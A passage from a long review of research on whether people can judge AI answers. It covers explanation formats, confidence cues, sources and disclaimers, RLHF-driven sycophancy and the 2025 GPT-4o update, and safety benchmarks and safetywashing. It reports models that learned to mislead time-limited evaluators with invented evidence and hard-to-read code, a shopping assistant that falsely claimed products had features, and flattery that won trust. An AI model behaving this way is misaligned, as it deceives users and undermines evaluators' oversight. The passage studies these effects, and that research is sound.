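| One-sided | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 0.54 |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% | 0.57 |

(The figures for correct judgements come from the paper's appendix. In the main text, some differ by up to 1.3 points, and traces and two-sided explanations tie at 60.4 per cent.)

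Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the other kinds persuaded people without informing them. Their criticism of one-sided explanations has some support. One-sided explanations raised acceptance from 57 to 66 per cent, and people who saw them accepted 58 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 47 per cent for people who saw both sides.

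The results don't support the same criticism of reasoning traces. Compared with showing only the answer, traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. If traces had only made people more trusting, both rates would have gone up. Traces also matched two-sided explanations on correct judgements, and the small difference in how often people accepted wrong answers could easily be due to chance.

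Every kind of explanation reduced false trust, which was highest among people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues suggest that these participants knew too little to judge an answer on its own. If so, even a one-sided argument gave people something to judge by, although it also led them to accept slightly more wrong answers.

False trust also depends on how often the model is wrong. When half of its answers are wrong, accepting answers at random gives a false trust rate of 50 per cent, so even the best result, 40.9 per cent, is not much better than guessing. If the model were right 80 per cent of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust with one-sided explanations would fall from 44 to about 16 per cent, even though people were no better at spotting errors.

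The experiment was also small. Participants made more correct judgements with two-sided explanations than with the bare answer (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after the simplest correction for four comparisons on each measure.

The best format also depends on how harmful errors are. If the same acceptance rates held for a tool that is right in 80 of 100 cases, people who saw traces would accept 60 right answers and about 11 wrong ones. People who saw two-sided explanations would accept about 54 right answers and 9 wrong ones. Traces would be the better choice unless accepting a wrong answer did more than about four times as much harm as accepting a right one did good.

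People's own opinion of an explanation was a poor guide to its value. Participants found 83 per cent of the one-sided explanations helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although another model had written them afterwards. They found only 57 per cent of the traces helpful. When they did find a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time and judged it correctly 56 per cent of the time. When they did not, they accepted it 36 per cent of the time and were correct 67 per cent of the time. A developer who chose explanations by user ratings would have picked the one-sided kind, which led people to accept the most wrong answers. (Palod and colleagues suspect that these arguments persuade because developers train models to give answers that please people.)

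### Displays of confidence

A cue helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it differs between them or leads people to look at something that does. A cheerful tone or a certification label accompanies every answer, so it cannot show which ones are wrong. A confidence score can help if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that showing a model's confidence can help people spot errors. In its experiments, people who saw a model's default explanations generally overestimated how accurate its answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's actual confidence in each answer, people judged its accuracy better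 and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Better-calibrated trust does not always lead to better decisions. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues found that showing confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy but did not make their decisions more accurate. People could not tell which answers with the same score were right, and they struggled with cases where the AI had low confidence. A student who learns that a model is only 55 per cent sure of an answer gains little if her only alternative is to guess.

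Confidence cues can also mislead people. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found that people were more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, even wrong ones, when it expressed high confidence. When it expressed low confidence, they tended to reject even accurate ones. Participants also considered the system more useful when its confidence was high, so a developer trying to raise satisfaction would have a reason to make it sound overconfident.

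The evidence on verbal hedges is mixed. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. Phrases like the one in the title made users less inclined to agree with the engine. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), such hedging reduced reliance on wrong answers, but the effect depended on the wording. Hedging every answer would probably only lower acceptance, but hedging mainly the doubtful ones could help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

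Some developers mark the doubtful parts of an answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the model more often without helping them detect its errors. Marking uncertain relations led people to check less outside the tool and rely more on the model and its cues. People may have treated the unmarked parts of an answer as safe, even though both displays were meant to make them careful. Skitka's students, who missed events that their aid failed to announce, may have made the same assumption.

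*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of showing how factual each part of an answer was likely to be. Participants preferred and trusted a version that colour-coded every phrase, and they found it easier to check for accuracy than plain text. That is a good sign, but it doesn't show that they caught more errors. In a follow-up that Do describes in *LLM Explainability*, hiding the less factual content, by removing it or replacing it with ambiguous statements, also raised trust. If the factuality scores are good, removing doubtful claims makes the answer more reliable, so some of the extra trust is warranted. But replacing a false claim with a vague one may hide the mistake that would have alerted the user.

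Trust gained or lost through these displays may also be short-lived. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,151 people in which confidence indicators and sources changed people's first impressions of an answer, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. In practice, users often never find out, so a misleading first impression may never be corrected. In interviews and a survey for the same project, people disagreed about what an AI's "confidence" meant.

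### Sources, warnings and extra effort

There is better evidence that sources help people spot errors than there is for most other cues. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports that sources also supported reliance on right answers, which suggests that they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones and didn't just make them suspicious.

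A source helps people spot errors only if it is real and they are willing to read it. Language models sometimes invent references, and these may look as reassuring as real ones to someone who doesn't open them. Augenstein found that people considered sources crucial but worried about their reliability and the effort of checking them.

Bo and colleagues directly compared three ways to stop people relying too much on a language model. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, then saw advice from the model GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers arranged for about half of the advice to be wrong. Some participants saw plain advice, and others saw one of these versions:

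- a disclaimer telling users to verify the information because the model might not know their full situation
- red and pink highlighting on words that the model had been unsure about
- an argument that implied the answer without stating it

The table covers only cases in which the advice differed from the participant's original answer. The d-prime figures again follow from the two rates.

| Version | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d-prime |
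|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Highlighting mainly made people follow less advice, whether right or wrong. Implied answers may have helped people tell right advice from wrong, but the improvement could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. The same sentence appeared under every answer, so it could not show people which advice was wrong. If the effect is real, the disclaimer probably made people read the model's argument more carefully.

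It is too early to recommend disclaimers on this evidence. The result rests on two logic questions, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve that balance when the same participants estimated the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see every day. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) reports weak and mixed effects from warning people about invented facts when they use an AI advisor provided by an organisation.

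The jar task shows that making advice harder to use can backfire. With plain advice, people moved more than halfway towards the model's estimate 80 per cent of the time when following it would have helped them, and 61 per cent of the time when it would not. In the implied-answer version, they had to finish the model's calculation themselves, and both figures fell to 45 per cent. Many people seem to have ignored the advice because using it was too much work.

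None of the three methods reliably helped people tell when they had gone wrong. On the logic questions, participants' confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the model than after they chose correctly.

Other designs make people think about one aspect of the AI's work before they accept it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several of these on people who used AI to plan and draft a piece of writing. People missed errors in the AI's plan least often when they examined its assumptions and most often when they considered "what if" questions. Looking for assumptions may have directed them to the places where the plan could be wrong.

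Benk and Sokol also cite *More Is Not Better*, a 2026 paper in which Victor Ojewale and colleagues studied visual uncertainty cues for people making decisions with a language model's help. Results from such experiments may not carry over to real products. About a third of the reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used simulated AI instead of a working system.

### Human-like manner

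A conversational style can raise trust without giving users any information about accuracy. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar think that conversation weakens people's usual belief that machines lack intuition and a human touch. Sundar adds that when a chatbot replies to users' exact questions, the answers seem tailored to them.

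The researchers also found that a verification tool could make people more sceptical. If people became more sceptical of all answers, they would reject more right ones as well as more wrong ones, which would only reverse the effect of the friendly manner. The tool would help people tell right answers from wrong ones if it showed them which claims had failed the check.

### When explanations help

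Explanations are most useful when checking an answer is easier than working it out. Someone may need several minutes to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633. If a program answers "89 and 97", they can check the answer with one multiplication, which would reveal any error. An explanation of how the program found the numbers would add very little.

Bo and colleagues recommend designing for this kind of checking, even if the system's workings remain partly hidden. They draw on a cost-benefit theory that people ignore an explanation if it is harder to understand than the task itself. This could be why implied answers did badly in the jar task, where participants could guess in seconds.

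The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of a user who stopped checking an aid once its failure rate had fallen to 3 per cent, because each check took 1 unit of effort and each uncaught failure lost her the equivalent of 20. If an explanation halves the effort of checking, checking is worthwhile whenever the aid fails in more than 2.5 per cent of cases. She will start checking again and catch all three failures in every 100 cases, spending 50 units on checks instead of losing 60 to failures. If the explanation is so long that a check takes 2 units, she will do better to ignore it.

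Palod and colleagues' results fit this account fairly well. On problems that participants did not know how to solve, they correctly judged 47 per cent of bare answers, 57 per cent of answers with a two-sided explanation and 59 per cent of answers with a trace. They may have been able to follow a step or notice a contradiction in reasoning they could not have produced. On problems they said they could solve at once, they correctly judged 80 per cent of bare answers, but only 64 per cent of answers with a trace and 62 per cent with a two-sided explanation. This drop may be due to chance, since few judgements fell into this group, but people who can already check an answer have little to gain from an argument about it.

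Developers can often make checking easier without adding any explanation. If a medical chatbot gives a nurse the maximum dose of a drug and links to the exact sentence in the official guidance, she can check the figure in a few seconds. A link to the front page of a 90-page document might reassure her just as much, but she would be unlikely to catch a wrong figure.

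## Does training on human approval make models more convincing than correct?

One widely used training method rewards models for answers that people approve of. If people approve of a polished wrong answer more than a plain right one, this method can unintentionally make a model better at writing polished wrong answers.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text and from examples of good answers. It then has four steps:

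1. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts.
2. People compare the answers and choose the ones they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
4. They adjust the first model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for changing it too much.

The scores usually follow a simple rule. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A with this probability:

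1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to choose either answer. If answer A scores 0.41 higher, 60 per cent of people will choose it, and if it scores 2.2 higher, 90 per cent will.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three measures of an answer. The first is correctness, as experts with unlimited time would judge it. Developers want correctness, but such experts are too expensive to use at scale, so developers collect the second measure, approval from people with limited time. The third is the score from a reward model trained to imitate that approval. The last step of training uses only this score, so Goodhart's law applies to it.

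Suppose a rater has three minutes to compare two answers about a 40-page lease. One is correct but hesitant, while the other is wrong but sounds confident and cites a clause. If the rater doesn't look up the clause, she will probably choose the wrong answer. The reward model then learns to give high scores to confident answers with citations, and training makes the language model write more of them, whether or not the cited clauses support them.

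Training on human approval can make models more convincing than correct when raters' errors consistently favour some kind of wrong answer. If raters are merely careless and overlook mistakes at random, right answers will still win more than half of the comparisons and get higher scores.

### When training makes models agree with mistakes

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users, or to agree with them when it should not. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when RLHF increases it. Consider a user who states a false belief. In the simplest case, all answers that agree with her have one score and all answers that correct her have another. An idealised version of RLHF then has this effect:

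odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(βg)

Here g is the agreeing answers' lead in score, and β is how strongly training favours high scores.

Suppose the model agrees with the false belief 30 per cent of the time before training, and raters prefer agreement to correction in 60 per cent of comparisons. The lead is then 0.41. With β at 1, training raises agreement to 39 per cent. With β at 5, it raises agreement to 76 per cent, so a mild preference among raters becomes a strong tendency in the model. If raters instead prefer correction in 60 per cent of comparisons, training with β at 5 reduces agreement to 5 per cent.

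Whether training on human approval makes a model agree more or less with users' mistakes depends on what raters reward. Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken opinion or challenge to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, and scored the answers with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

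Approval thus favoured the truth more often than not, and any general claim that RLHF teaches models to mislead has to account for this. But a model trained with full RLHF agreed with users' mistakes more often than the version before it.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers. Someone who holds a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it, whereas an independent rater often won't hold that belief.

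### A test with time-limited evaluators

Wen and colleagues ran the first prominent experiment on whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten computing or electronics students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write tests and run the program.

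The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. The specialised one imitated people's judgements of similar arguments. The general one imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. For programming, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

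| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely improved on either task. If it didn't change at all, the figures imply that evaluators approved about 14 more wrong programs in every 100 and no more right ones, and that with the specialised reward they approved about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones. With that reward, they were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for tossing a coin.

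Evaluators still made an effort, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540). The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and readers found its invented evidence more persuasive. Its programs were harder to follow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One of its faulty programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's faulty program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, yet its evaluator could easily find the error.

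### The missing passages

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) that bugs in the training code may have caused much of this effect. They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

During training, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones lacked enough information to settle the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any passage. The language model therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to recognise it.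 Training could improve almost nothing except how good the arguments sounded.

Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three set-ups, the one with questions and the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen from about 52 to about 50 per cent.

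They then put the missing-text bugs back but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from including the full passage. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests the original decline also depended on the older model or on how it answered.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, because real evaluators also work with incomplete information. They noted that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. Their reply has some merit, since nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. But the evaluators in their own experiment could at least consult the passage, and Chandna and colleagues point out that the earlier judges had other information to go on. The original paper also did not mention these limits, and it presented its training as standard practice.

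The critique is incomplete. Chandna and colleagues had little computing power and did not rerun the specialised reward or the programming task. They did find that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Their result undermines the finding that approval rose without correctness, but they did not repeat the human evaluations, so it leaves open whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing.

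Training on human approval could make a model more accurate and also more convincing when it is wrong. Suppose accuracy rises from 49 to 72 per cent, while evaluators' approval of wrong answers rises from 47 to 70 per cent, as it did in the original experiment. In every 100 answers, evaluators would then accept about 20 wrong ones instead of 24. They would be somewhat better off overall, but worse at noticing when the model had failed.

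Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in commercial products trained on users' feedback. They doubt only that the experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers use paid annotators, who are not the people asking the questions.

### Shoppers who cannot check

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a case in which the model did have the information it needed. An AI shopping assistant could see a table of product features, while the customer could see only prices. The researchers compared what a small Llama model claimed about the cheapest product when the customer wanted a particular feature, before and after RLHF aimed at customers' immediate satisfaction.

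| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | Claimed the feature was present, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The trained assistant said yes more often in every case. Its claims also became less informative about which products had the feature. Their d-prime, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, fell from 2.3 to 1.5. Liang and colleagues conclude that training weakened the connection between the facts and the model's claims more than it confused the model about the facts.

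The customers' satisfaction was a poor guide because they rated the assistant before they could find out what they had bought. In *RLHS* (2025), which used the same kind of simulated shop, satisfaction ratings rose during ordinary RLHF while the real benefit to customers fell and eventually turned negative. When the ratings reflected a simulated outcome of the purchase, the assistant admitted that products lacked features, and customers did much better. This matches the worked example, in which good feedback made reliability the better way to win trust.

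The shop was a simulation designed so that customers could not check, whereas many real products have a returns policy and a specification sheet. The experiment still shows the effect in a model that had access to the relevant facts, so the bugs in Wen and colleagues' code cannot explain it.

### Flattery and trust

Training on human approval rewards sycophancy only if people approve of it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common sycophancy was. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of a set of Reddit posts where the forum's readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong.

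Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects. In two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o, over eight rounds. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

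In the live chats, people who had talked to the flattering version felt 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined disputes, the flattering version made people feel 43 to 62 per cent more in the right and 21 to 28 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted the flattering AI more, rating it 6 to 8 per cent higher on capability and dependability and 6 to 9 per cent higher on moral qualities such as truthfulness and integrity. They were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. The flattering model thus scored better on ability and integrity, two of Mayer and colleagues' grounds for trust, although it had taken the user's side without weighing the case.

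The experiments had no neutral condition, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Participants met an AI that either approved or disapproved, so the results cannot show whether flattery raised trust or criticism lowered it. It is also unclear whether the people in the live chats were misled, because nobody else had judged their conflicts and some of those people may have owed no apology. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm, because outsiders had agreed that the person was in the wrong.

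Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement, one mildly sycophantic and one strongly sycophantic. They tested each version on standard questions, and separately under pressure from a simulated user who kept insisting on a wrong answer. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. In another, 198 people used one of the versions to improve two emails.

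| Version | General knowledge | Accuracy under pressure | Discussions after which people changed their opinion | Improvement in emails (0 to 5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | 36.1% | 0.34 |
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% | 37.7% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 35.7% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 38.9% | 0.24 |

All four versions had about the same amount of knowledge, but the accurate version was far better at sticking to a correct answer. Yet people found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They rated their trust in it at 3.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version.

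People did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one, which counts against the simple view that flattery wins approval. The four versions also did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in how good the finished emails were. Perhaps people rate a model lower for disagreeing with them, but no higher for extra flattery when it is already agreeable, as the ordinary version was. A developer who followed these ratings would have no reason to make the model more sycophantic, but would have a reason not to make it more accurate.

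Naveed and Fain could not separate disagreement from tone, so a warmer version might have been equally accurate and better liked. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so no participant knowingly chose a wrong answer over a right one.

Agreement can also slow learning when the truth is easy to define. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three had to be even. After each guess, a chatbot supplied another example. Of those using an ordinary chatbot, 5.9 per cent found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who saw random examples that fitted it. Even a perfectly rational person who guesses "increases by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 becomes more confident without learning anything if she believes the examples are independent of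 her guess.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

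OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users were rating answers to their own prompts, the arrangement Shapira and colleagues expect to be most prone to sycophancy.

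Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But some of the company's expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for it. The company released the model despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

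Within two days of the full release, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and further feedback that something was wrong. On the Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it started to restore the earlier version. User feedback therefore both contributed to the problem and helped expose it. Timing may partly explain the difference. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

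OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when trials with users look good. Its account is credible on the main point because the admission went against the company's interest. The account is weaker on causes, since OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal.

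### Rewarding correctness directly

For some tasks, developers can train models without relying on human approval. They can run a program against a full set of tests or have software check a mathematical proof, and reward only what passes. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The tests have to be thorough, since rewarding models for passing only the two easiest tests produced the programs that fooled evaluators.

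Where no such check exists, developers can subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the earlier example, this penalty equals the agreeing answers' lead of 0.41 and returns agreement to its original 30 per cent. But applying it requires detecting both when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees with the mistake, and it does not reduce agreement below the original level.

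The evidence is stronger for flattery than for deception about facts. Theory predicts that training on approval will increase flattery wherever raters favour it, reward models score agreement higher on a substantial minority of prompts, and OpenAI reported this effect in GPT-4o. The evidence that such training makes a model better at defending wrong answers comes mainly from Wen and colleagues' contested experiment and from a simulated shop. The GPT-4o case does little to settle this, because OpenAI reported that the model pleased people too much but did not measure whether they accepted more of its errors. A better test would repeat Wen and colleagues' human evaluations on a model that had the full passages in training, and count how many of its remaining wrong answers people approve.

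## Do safety benchmarks show that systems are getting safer?

Safety benchmarks provide evidence that does not depend on what users think of a model. Each benchmark scores a model's responses to a set of prompts or tasks, for example by the share of dangerous requests it refuses. Rising scores can show that newer models behave better on those prompts or tasks, but they are much weaker evidence that the models are safer in general. Scores can also rise because a model knows more, or because the scoring rule rewards something other than good judgement.

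### Separating safety from capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks follow a model's general ability. They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, including school mathematics and medical questions. They rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and spread, then combined them into one number for each model:

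Capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results on which the models differ most. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always spread the models further apart.) This combination, called the first principal component, accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' results. Models that did well on one test generally did well on the others, so the score is roughly like an overall exam mark.

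Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability, ranked them again by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings. They used Spearman's correlation, which without ties is:

Correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Suppose five models, ranked from most to least capable, come second, first, third, fifth and fourth on a safety benchmark. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80 per cent. The mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 40 per cent as low.

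The table gives some of their results. They scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer.

| Benchmark | What raises the score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that a judge model rates highly | 78.7% |
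| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that visitors prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated text that bypasses safeguards | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Getting questions about hazardous biology wrong | −87.5% |

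Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. These benchmarks included MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two common measures of alignment (how well a model does what people want), and QuALITY, which researchers had used to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A company could raise its scores on all three by training a larger model, then report the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, whether or not the company means to mislead anyone.

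The benchmarks' names were a poor guide to what they measured. ANLI and GCG both count as tests of robustness to attack, but ANLI, a set of language questions chosen because they fooled earlier models, had a correlation with capability of 81.5 per cent, while GCG's was −28.4 per cent.

Even two measures of the same property can differ in how closely they track accuracy. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. One common measure, the Brier score, correlated with the accuracy of chat models at 95.5 per cent, while a purer measure of calibration error correlated with accuracy at 20.1 per cent. The Brier score adds calibration error to a second term, which for a yes-or-no question is p(1 − p), where p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. A model that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of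 the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, and lower is better, so the second model seems better calibrated only because it is more accurate.

### What a correlation leaves open

Systems can become safer even when their safety benchmark scores correlate highly with general capability. If a medical chatbot learns more pharmacology and recommends fewer dangerous doses, patients who use it are safer, even if nobody at the company was working on safety. But the correlation casts doubt on the claim that dedicated safety work produced the gain. Ren and colleagues argue that if a property improves with capability anyway, safety researchers may do more good by working on problems that larger models will still have.

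They also warn that growing capability can increase risk. The more capable models in their study knew more about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking, so the same improvement could both protect patients and help someone poison people. Neither TruthfulQA nor WMDP can show which effect is larger.

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is about 62 per cent for MT-Bench and 39 per cent for Chatbot Arena. Some of the remaining variation is chance, but some may reflect how developers trained their models.

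A comparison across models also cannot show whether a particular method works. If a team changes how it trains one model, and the model's TruthfulQA score rises while its capability stays the same, the team has good evidence that the method helped. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers have often agreed to compare methods on the same model and then abandoned the rule once a benchmark became popular. That is a reason to distrust headline scores more than controlled experiments.

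A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would measure nothing, yet its scores would on average have no correlation with capability. Negative correlations need to be interpreted case by case. WMDP's is almost built in, because models lose points for knowing the answers. The negative correlation for sycophancy is more informative, because nothing in the scoring required more capable models to agree with users more often.

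These results are also dated. The study's models included Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far weaker than current ones, and a benchmark's relation to capability can change. Ren and colleagues suspect that ANLI measured something other than general ability in earlier models and only later became another test of it. They therefore want developers to recalculate the correlations as training methods change.

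### A high score for always answering "unsafe"

A benchmark can be independent of capability and still reward the wrong behaviour. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues examined four benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, such as fraud, when a user requests them.

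The clearest result concerns R-Judge, whose main score is called F1. It combines precision (the share of the records a model labels unsafe that really are) with recall (the share of unsafe records that it labels unsafe):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Now consider a program that answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is simply the proportion of unsafe records in the benchmark, p. Its score is therefore:

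F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

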